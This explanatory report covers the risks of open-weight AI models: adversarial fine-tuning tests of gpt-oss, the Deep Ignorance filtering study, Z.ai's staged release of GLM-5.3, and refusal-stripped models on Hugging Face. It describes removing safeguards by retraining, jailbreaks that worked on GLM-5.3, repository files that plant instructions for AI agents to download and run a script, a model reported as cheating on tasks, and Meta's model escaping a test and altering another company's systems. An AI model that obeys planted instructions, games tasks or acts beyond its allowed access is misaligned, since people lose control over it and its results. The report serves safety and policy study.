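The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same extra training. Extra training might have raised their scores too. But the team may also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, since it used fairly small training sets and gave the model only basic tools. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the steps an attacker would take, and some had margins of error of several points.

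The comparison with o3 has a different weakness, because OpenAI may notice misuse of o3 and close the account, which it can't do for downloaded copies of gpt-oss. Two models with equal scores can therefore carry different risks. The version of o3 without refusals doesn't account for this, because it represents an attacker who has already got past the refusals without OpenAI noticing.

Wallace and colleagues also recommend that developers consider absolute risk, since small increases could add up to High capability.

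### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of the six most urgent. One of these led to further checks on ProtocolQA, an early version of which had overestimated performance. The o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations, so a faulty ProtocolQA could have changed whether a model counted as High.

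OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in biology and chemistry before the tests, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not whether its thresholds were appropriate.

METR also pointed out that OpenAI's threat model excluded attackers who build on someone else's retraining. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from that model. OpenAI's test assumed that one adversary would do all the work on a limited budget. But people who adapt open models build on one another's versions, and the original developer can't predict how much of an attacker's work others will already have done.

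### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material, especially in biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To find out whether the cut had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. After they removed o4-mini's refusals as well, the two models performed about equally well in biology, so the cut had apparently made little difference.

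O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much better result with stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. These models are small by commercial standards, but the team could give them the same design and vary only the data and safeguards.

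The full filter worked in four steps:

1. The team took 24,453 scientific documents on biology that could have both peaceful and harmful uses, and used an existing language model to extract a list of key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents had too few matches to need further checks and stayed in the data.
3. The remaining documents went to a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The team had trained it on about 198,000 examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text.
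4. The team removed documents that the classifier scored above a set threshold and kept the others. It then made up the difference in length, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used for the last stage of training. The milder version applied the same rule to the main set and used the classifier only on the last-stage set, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

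To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

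They found no loss of ability outside biology, on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models learned some of it but remained well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps.

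The team mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous topics. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. Filtering is therefore better suited to a model that many people will modify for harmless reasons.

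The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than a trained refusal

A model acquires most of its knowledge during its main training, and the developer usually teaches it to refuse afterwards. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request, but the knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes this kind of change as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. An attacker only has to undo the refusal training to use those abilities. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which is meant to suppress the knowledge itself, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

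If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to supply it. The attack itself takes little computing. Each one in the Deep Ignorance experiments took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much. Good data is harder to get. The researchers who assembled the hazardous-biology documents and related tests, along with similar sets for other fields, reported spending more than $200,000, even though that material is fairly harmless. Collecting truly dangerous material could require considerably more expertise. Filtering should therefore do more to stop novices than to stop a well-funded laboratory that already has the documents.

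This protection depends on the harm requiring specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove material on a whole scientific or technical field. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple behaviour such as writing abusive text. Filtering is unlikely to stop a model from writing a fraudulent bank notice, because the model could learn everything it needs from ordinary business letters.

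OpenAI's filtering may also have made so little difference because it only halved the biology data, which still left a large model plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers publish too little about their methods to compare them precisely.

### When the user supplies the information

Filtering removes facts from the training data, but the model can still use those facts if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that can summarise an unfamiliar paper for a student can also summarise it for someone with harmful aims. Many AI products can also search the web, so the user may not have to find the paper.

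Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous material in the prompt. But when the researchers retrained a model and also supplied the relevant text, none of the defences worked, alone or in combination.

In 2025 the team did not consider this a serious problem, because someone who could find the information with a search tool could read it without the model's help. The lead author has since changed his mind, writing that he had thought too much in terms of the chatbots of the time (O'Brien, 2026). He knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who already has a technical paper might still need help to carry out what it describes.

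O'Brien now worries that the study made filtering look too good and that companies will treat it as a complete solution. He thinks filtering may work for a while. But nobody yet knows how to reliably stop a model from relearning dangerous material, or from reasoning about it when a user provides it, and he thinks developers urgently need to find a way.

### Which developers do any of this

Specialists mostly agree on what developers should do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies data curation and full-access audits, in which testers have the weights and can modify the model, as two of the most important measures. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, call worst-case testing a necessary step before release and want it to cover many kinds of modification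 besides fine-tuning, including compressing a model or merging it with another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both data curation and testing under malicious fine-tuning, and treats open-weight safety as a shared interest among countries because the models cross borders.

Few developers follow this advice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations that suit open weights and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. Casper and colleagues identified gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it under adversarial fine-tuning before release.

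More developers report filtering their data. The UK AI Security Institute names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but notes that the public doesn't know exactly how they filter or how well it works. Anthropic has published research in which filtering reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones, though it does not release the weights of its Claude models.

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data but kept general coding skills, and it gave unusually specific figures when it introduced the model in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The filtered model's failure rate was twice as high, at 19% rather than 9.5%, but it still did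 better than its predecessor. O'Brien considers the effect weak.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that Moonshot removed the material from two later stages of training, whereas the filtering in Deep Ignorance began with the main training set. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had already learned about hacking from its earlier training data, an attacker might find it relatively easy to restore that knowledge. The 81.0% score doesn't measure this risk, because it describes the model before anyone has retrained it. Moonshot would need a test like OpenAI's to estimate what an attacker could recover.

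Better safeguards inside the weights would reduce the need for such tests, but current ones are not reliable. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) reported that university researchers and the nonprofit FAR.AI had tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them.

Research on filtering is slow because a developer may have to finish a long training run before discovering that a filter failed, and then start again. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, will need stricter filters. A dangerous ability might emerge from documents that are individually harmless.

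### How quickly the tests go out of date

A worst-case test shows only what the testers could achieve with the methods they had at the time. The cybersecurity part of the gpt-oss study became outdated especially quickly. In 2025, no model in the study could complete a simulated network attack without hints. According to TechInformed, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed one in 2026. The networks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but open-weight models have clearly improved. CAISI, the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute, gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. The test records which stages of building an exploit a model reaches. On 41 tasks involving the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the highest stage, where an attacker can run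 any code they choose. The most capable comparison models reached it on an average of 20. The testers had disabled the system-level safeguards of the American closed models in the comparison.

The old weights can also become more dangerous without modification if the software around them improves. Many of gpt-oss's failures in 2025 involved time limits and tools, and better software might prevent some of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that more elaborate tools could have improved its performance.

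One reply is that OpenAI allowed for some of this progress by testing with its own best training methods and a budget few attackers could match. Another is that attackers will move on to newer models. If someone finds a way to make gpt-oss better at hacking in 2026, it may matter little when Kimi K3.1 Pro is available. This second reply is reasonable for gpt-oss, but much less so for whichever open-weight model is currently the strongest. It also doesn't account for the total risk, which may keep rising as the marginal risk of each old model falls.

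Developers could repeat the tests after release, warn the companies that run the model and use the results to decide whether to publish the next one. The pre-release results also help those companies. A company that reads the gpt-oss study will know not to rely on the model's refusals if it chooses a derivative.

### What filtering may cost

A strict filter also removes material that doctors, biologists and security staff need. In Deep Ignorance, the keyword search flagged 9.36% of the documents for the last stage of training. The classifier judged nearly half of those acceptable, so the stricter filter, which skipped the classifier, removed a good deal of ordinary science. Both versions of the filter removed every flagged document from the main training set. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such large cuts might affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

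They expect better classifiers to reduce the loss. Legitimate users can also supply the missing material. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could give a filtered model its own papers, which the model should be able to use. The provider of a closed service could even reserve a library of sensitive papers for customers it trusts. With open weights, nobody can separate trusted users from others, and an attacker can supply papers just as the laboratory can.

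One of O'Brien's readers on the forum LessWrong argued that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics, and that the only way to prevent this would be to remove knowledge or reasoning ability that makes the model useful. Deep Ignorance can't settle whether models can do this because its models were too weak. O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to become less effective as models improve.

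The trade-off is probably harder in cybersecurity than in biology. Bengio and colleagues note that coding ability is commercially valuable and also useful for attacks. Repairing a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help organisations secure old software that gets little attention. Its internal test measured finding flaws as well as exploiting them, so the 9.5-point drop in Kimi K3.1 Pro's score may partly reflect the loss of skills that defenders would have wanted.

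## Releasing in stages while the developer still controls the weights: GLM-5.3

After testing a model, a developer can release it in stages, often giving access to a few trusted testers first and then to customers of its own service, and publishing the weights last. Until the weights are public, the developer can watch how people use the model, and can modify the model or cancel publication. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, and later co-wrote a risk framework that uses the release as an example.

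### Why Z.ai held back the weights

Z.ai deliberately added hacking-related material to GLM-5.3's training data, whereas Moonshot filtered such material out of some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, which included exercises in finding software flaws. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* documentation says the company expected the model to get better at finding flaws but was surprised by how quickly it went on to plan complete attacks. The table gives the results Z.ai published, with Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 for comparison.

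| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploiting real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks completed on a six-hour budget, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws and well behind at exploiting them, although exploitation was where it had improved most.

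Z.ai announced the model on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It also presented the release as good for defenders, and offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers wanted it.

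### Who got access, and when

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, that wider access and an API followed, and that the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Their source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, before it published the weights. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Z.ai planned, but weaker evidence that the company followed the plan.

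Other reports suggest that the early stages overlapped. Van Weelie (2026), in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*, wrote that customers could use the model at launch through Z.ai's coding subscription, but not yet through a public API. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article written before the weights came out, lists API prices and subscriptions from $18 a month. If both are right, any period when only security partners had the model was over by the day Z.ai announced it.

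The date of the last stage is also uncertain. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, dates their release to 25 August, 11 days after Z.ai announced the model. The files may have appeared on Hugging Face before Z.ai announced them.

The table shows what Z.ai could normally have observed at each stage.

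| Who could use the model | From when | What Z.ai could see | What Z.ai could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected security partners | By 14 August | Who they were and what they reported | Change the model, end access, cancel publication |
| Coding subscribers | 14 August | Prompts, answers and accounts | The same, and add filters or close accounts |
| API customers | Before the weights came out | Requests under each customer's account, but often not the end user | The same |
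| Anyone with enough hardware | 25 or 28 August | Download counts, public derivatives, and use of its own service | Control its own service, enforce its licence, change its next model |

Someone planning an attack could have subscribed in the first two weeks, but Z.ai would have had a record of their requests and could have closed their account. Once the weights were public, that person could run the model privately, keep a copy that nobody could withdraw, and remove the safeguards.

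The licence gives Z.ai a little influence over others after the last stage. A company whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $10 billion must pass a security review before it sells access to the model, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. This affects only the largest cloud companies, as noze points out. Z.ai could use the review to ask them how they detect misuse, but smaller providers and people who host the model themselves don't need to pass it.

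The delay also didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash (321 billion) while those of the larger model (753 billion) were still pending. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the larger model. Flash has an ordinary MIT licence, which doesn't require a security review.

### What Z.ai published about its tests

The *GLM-5.3* model card on Hugging Face reports results on 16 benchmarks, three of them on hacking, and describes the settings in enough detail for others to try to reproduce the results. It does not report how often the model refuses harmful requests, or what happens when someone retrains it. Neither the card nor Z.ai's documentation explains what the two weeks of safety evaluation found, or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. Outsiders can check Z.ai's evidence that the model is capable, but not its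 reasons for thinking the weights were safe enough to publish. OpenAI published much more safety evidence for gpt-oss.

Z.ai published more about its work with security teams. Since GLM-5.2, several teams in China had been running its models on real software. Experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates, leaving 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. The oldest flaw was about 40 years old. Z.ai keeps a public ledger of which flaws are public and which are still going through disclosure. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the collaborators, including Tsinghua University and the security company Qi An Xin, but it's not clear whether the same teams received early access in August.

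Several independent tests were published after the weights were released. On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the researchers also made a copy with weaker refusals that could still do most normal tasks. At the end of October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the testing company Irregular had seen the model succeed at multistage attacks.

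Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so their comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI found similar results for GLM-5.2, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. By the time these findings on GLM-5.3 appeared, Z.ai could use them only for its own service and its next model.

### Why an open release should meet a lower threshold

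The framework adapts an earlier one by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab to models whose developers lose control of them at release. Three of the new framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its favourable description of the GLM-5.3 release shouldn't count as an independent assessment. The GLM-5.3 model card doesn't report the kind of worst-case test that the framework calls for.

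Tse and colleagues assess a release along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model, under which rules and with what oversight | People can run it anywhere, with no central monitoring |
| Threat source | The people, errors or faults that could cause harm | Everyone gets access at once, from ordinary users to teams with the developer's own resources |
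| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | What matters is the most that someone could get out of the weights after modifying them |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can use the model too, but may not adapt quickly enough |

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues intend this as an overall judgement and do not give a formula.

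One argument for a lower threshold is that a developer can stop some misuse of a closed model, such as o3, but has little control over an equally capable open one, such as gpt-oss. Attackers also don't all need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can strip them and upload the result for others to download. An open release should therefore count as dangerous at a level of capability that might still be acceptable in a closed one.

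This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't determine how much lower the threshold should be, and the framework gives no figure. If the threshold is too low, defenders lose a useful model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that openness can make a society more resilient and that developers could raise the threshold as more people help find threats. They also accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a developer that wants to publish has considerable room to justify doing so.

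### A hypothetical model in the three zones

The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Suppose that a developer measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100. It would accept a score of up to 60 for a closed model, but only 40 for an open one. Its new model scores 35 as trained, and 50 after the developer's own testers remove the refusals and retrain it for hacking. (These numbers are invented.)

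In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a way for people to report problems. The model belongs in the yellow zone, even though its score of 35 seems to qualify for green, because the risk must also be acceptable for modified versions, which can reach 50. Risk in the yellow zone is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer could give vetted researchers access, or host the model itself while deciding whether to publish the weights.

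Suppose the developer gives the model to security teams for six months. They find several hundred flaws in common software, and the companies that make the software fix most of them. Meanwhile, other open-weight models reach the same score of 50. The marginal risk is now smaller and society is better prepared, so the developer could reasonably move the model to the green zone.

The tests might instead show that a modified version scores 80 and can shut down a hospital's network without help. That would put the model in the red zone, and the developer should suspend the release. If somebody discovered this a month after publication, the model would also move to the red zone, but the developer could no longer withdraw it. Hospitals would have to strengthen their networks, and hubs could remove the copies they store.

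Tse and colleagues don't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, though staged release is one of their options for yellow-zone models. They also don't specify what such a model must achieve before its developer publishes the weights. This gap is serious because publication removes any access limits that had made the risk tolerable.

### Whether staging reduces risk or delays it

A staged release only delays the risk unless something changes before the weights come out. The developer might improve the model or decide not to publish the weights, or other people might fix weaknesses that attackers would have used.

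Z.ai may have improved GLM-5.3's safeguards during the delay, but the later tests suggest they remained weak. It announced the length of the delay in advance and published the weights on time or slightly early. It could have waited longer if the results had been bad, but two weeks is very little time to discover a serious problem, retrain a model and test it again.

Repairs to other people's software are the best reason for staging, since a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever model an attacker uses. But a known flaw may not be repaired yet, and Z.ai's ledger includes flaws still going through disclosure. Once a repair is available, people also have to install it. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed browser flaw. The model combined that flaw with another known one to build a working exploit. This took 20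 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. Anyone who hadn't updated their browser would have been exposed, so defenders need time to install repairs as well as to find flaws.

Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders much more time. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic limited access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 later performed about as well in one of Anthropic's tests, building complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

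Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is consistent with the lag of 4 to 7 months that UK AISI had measured for open models in hacking. Z.ai's two weeks account for little more than a tenth of that time. Most of the head start came from Anthropic's decision not to release its model widely and from the time Z.ai needed to catch up.

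Such leads can disappear quickly. In July tests, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on ExploitBench, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. GLM-5.3's weights came out the following month, and in Anthropic's tests the model built complete exploits on the same benchmark.

Delay also disadvantages defenders who are not among the selected partners. A small hospital's security staff might want to run the model privately on their own systems, but they can't until the weights are published. Developers could help by admitting more defenders earlier, though each addition makes it harder to keep attackers out.

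Other developers have also considered opening access gradually. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July, two weeks before Z.ai's announcement. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of staged release, which they think lets developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step. According to them, Meta acknowledges in its current framework, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, that methods for monitoring models after their weights are released are still immature. If that is right, developers should learn as much as they can while the model is still on their own servers.

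Meta's recent practice is a looser kind of staging. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta offered its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 through an API from 9 July and planned to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. Meta could learn from misuse of 1.1 before releasing 1.2, but it would still have to test whatever had changed between them.

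### The dispute over restricting open weights

Z.ai decided for itself how long to wait and what to publish. In 2026, governments and companies were arguing about whether the developer alone should make that choice. MacCarthy reports that some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in response to alleged distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. NVIDIA helped lead an industry campaign against such restrictions.

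NVIDIA also signed the July letter against prohibiting open weights. According to CBS News, the letter's more than 70 signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models also let people find and fix flaws.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied a few days later. His disagreement about safeguards is narrower than it first appears, because someone can doubt that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and still oppose a ban. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded more directly to GLM-5.3, warning on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

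All these companies have commercial interests in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips people use to run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Defenders found thousands of flaws with Z.ai's models, but they found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview, without Anthropic publishing its weights. So defenders need capable models, but not necessarily public weights. The companies' best remaining argument is that public weights help defenders whom a closed developer doesn't select, or whose legitimate work its safeguards block. The best argument against publication is that it helps every attacker too, and that a developer can't reverse it if attackers turn out to benefit more.

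### Whether the American review should include open models

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for AI models before release. Little about it is public, but in August 2026 it apparently excluded open-weight models, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy thinks this is a mistake because ordinary use of an open model carries foreseeable risks, just as use of a closed one does. He argues that a business decision to publish the weights doesn't justify skipping the tests.

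MacCarthy gives Meta as an example. During security testing, its Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet through a tester's configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. He sees no reason to test version 1.2 less rigorously just because Meta plans to publish its weights.

A review can be useful even if attackers can remove the safeguards it approves, because reviewers can test a modified version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the release by that result. They would have to do so before publication, so any useful review needs a period in which the developer still holds the weights. MacCarthy gives a different answer to the common objection that removable safeguards make review pointless. He argues that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for example through fine-tuning, and nobody thinks closed developers should therefore do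 without them. This is only partly convincing, since the developer of a closed model may notice the attempt and respond.

A review would also need some consequence for models that fail. MacCarthy wants to ban them. Critics argue that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign services and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage. He thinks a ban could work within the United States through the companies most people depend on to get or run a large model, such as Hugging Face and the major cloud providers. It would do much less against someone who had already saved a copy and owned the hardware to run it.

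## What a model hub can see and remove: Hugging Face and models stripped of refusals

By early October 2026, about five weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, people were uploading versions of the model to Hugging Face and advertising them as having its refusals removed. Hugging Face took down one of these versions and left others up. As the largest hub, it can probably do more than any other company to make them hard to find, but it has to judge them from their files and their uploaders' descriptions.

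### What Hugging Face knows about an upload

Every model on Hugging Face has its own page, called a repository, which holds the files and usually a description. The page shows which account uploaded the files. The uploader can add tags, choose a licence and declare the parent model (the model they started from). Hugging Face also counts downloads over the last 30 days and in total.

Hugging Face stores the files, so it can also inspect them. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company Protect AI scans models on the site for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download anything.

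Like any hub, Hugging Face can't see what happens to a model once someone downloads it. Often it doesn't know who downloaded it either, since anyone can download most models without an account, as the French technology site Clubic points out. The download count doesn't help much, because a thousand downloads might mean a thousand people or one company whose servers fetch the file every time they restart.

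Hugging Face also cannot remove copies hosted elsewhere. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five repositories with harmful files. Two contained a Windows Trojan, and the other three contained instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five had names advertising that the model was uncensored, so the likely victims were people looking for such models. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available through Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own online library. The file's page there showed 173 downloads.

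Malware is easy for a hub to judge because a Trojan harms whoever opens the file. A model without refusals is harder to judge because the same file might help a criminal or a security researcher.

### From complaint to removal

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" beforehand to minimise the risk of people using a model to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' copy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, captured in August 2026. Because the first rule depends on what a model was "designed" to do, the maker of a model without refusals can say that they designed it for something else, even though it may help an intruder.

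The usual route from a complaint to a removal has five steps:

1. Someone clicks "Report the repository" on the model's page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describes the problem.
2. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, and the model's owner can reply there.
3. Hugging Face's staff review the report.
4. If they decide to act, they can ask the owner for changes, lower the model's ranking, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, restrict interactions, remove or disable the model, or suspend or close the account. For models that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face also considers asking the owner to make the model private, or gating it, which means that people must meet conditions before they can download it.
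5. An owner who disagrees can complain to Hugging Face or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

Hugging Face has long preferred the milder measures. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it promised to help users and owners settle conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". Staff can also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owners of an app that its gallery broke the policy. The owners could still edit the app, and staff would reinstate it once the owners had removed the offending material or added safeguards.

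That approach suits an owner who made a mistake. If the owner removed a model's refusals on purpose, they may be willing to change only the description.

The process also depends on someone complaining, although Hugging Face could search for problems itself. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a critical report on sexual deepfakes, describes a prototype that automatically tests apps on the site for one kind of harmful output. A similar program could send harmful requests to each new language model and count the refusals. But a low count wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model, because Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

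### How many models advertise missing refusals

Uploaders usually label these models openly because they want people to find them. Common labels include "uncensored", "abliterated" (a coinage for models modified to stop refusing), and "Heretic", the name of a popular tool.

The three available counts each used a different method. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from late May 2026, gives the number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the publication Transformer, counted models with any of the three labels. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the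 17,727 results and discard the irrelevant ones.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Models listed as abliterated | About 600 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | More than 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original models with refusals removed | 3,471 |
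| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |

The number has clearly grown since 2024, but the May and July figures cover different labels, so comparing them doesn't show how much it grew between those months. Even the July figure is only about 0.2% of the site's models, which NVIDIA put at more than 3 million in September.

These counts rely on what uploaders advertise. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so some of them still refuse fairly often. The counts also leave out models that lost their refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning, since nobody labels those. 10a Labs also did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

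People made about 89 original models stripped of refusals a month before an automated tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Uploads peaked in early 2026 at between 879 and 1,077 a month, or about 30 to 35 a day. A small team could review that many by hand, so volume alone doesn't explain why Hugging Face leaves most of them up.

### The model that Hugging Face removed

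The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face took down in early October was labeled "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other models on the site in November. One was another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which the uploader claimed refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. People had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another was an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1.

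The policy suggests that the models were treated differently because the first one's name stated a forbidden purpose, while "unrestricted" doesn't state any purpose. But this can't be the whole explanation, because other models that remained on the site were also advertised for attacks. One GLM-5.3 derivative is described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claim to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. It may have received a complaint about that one.

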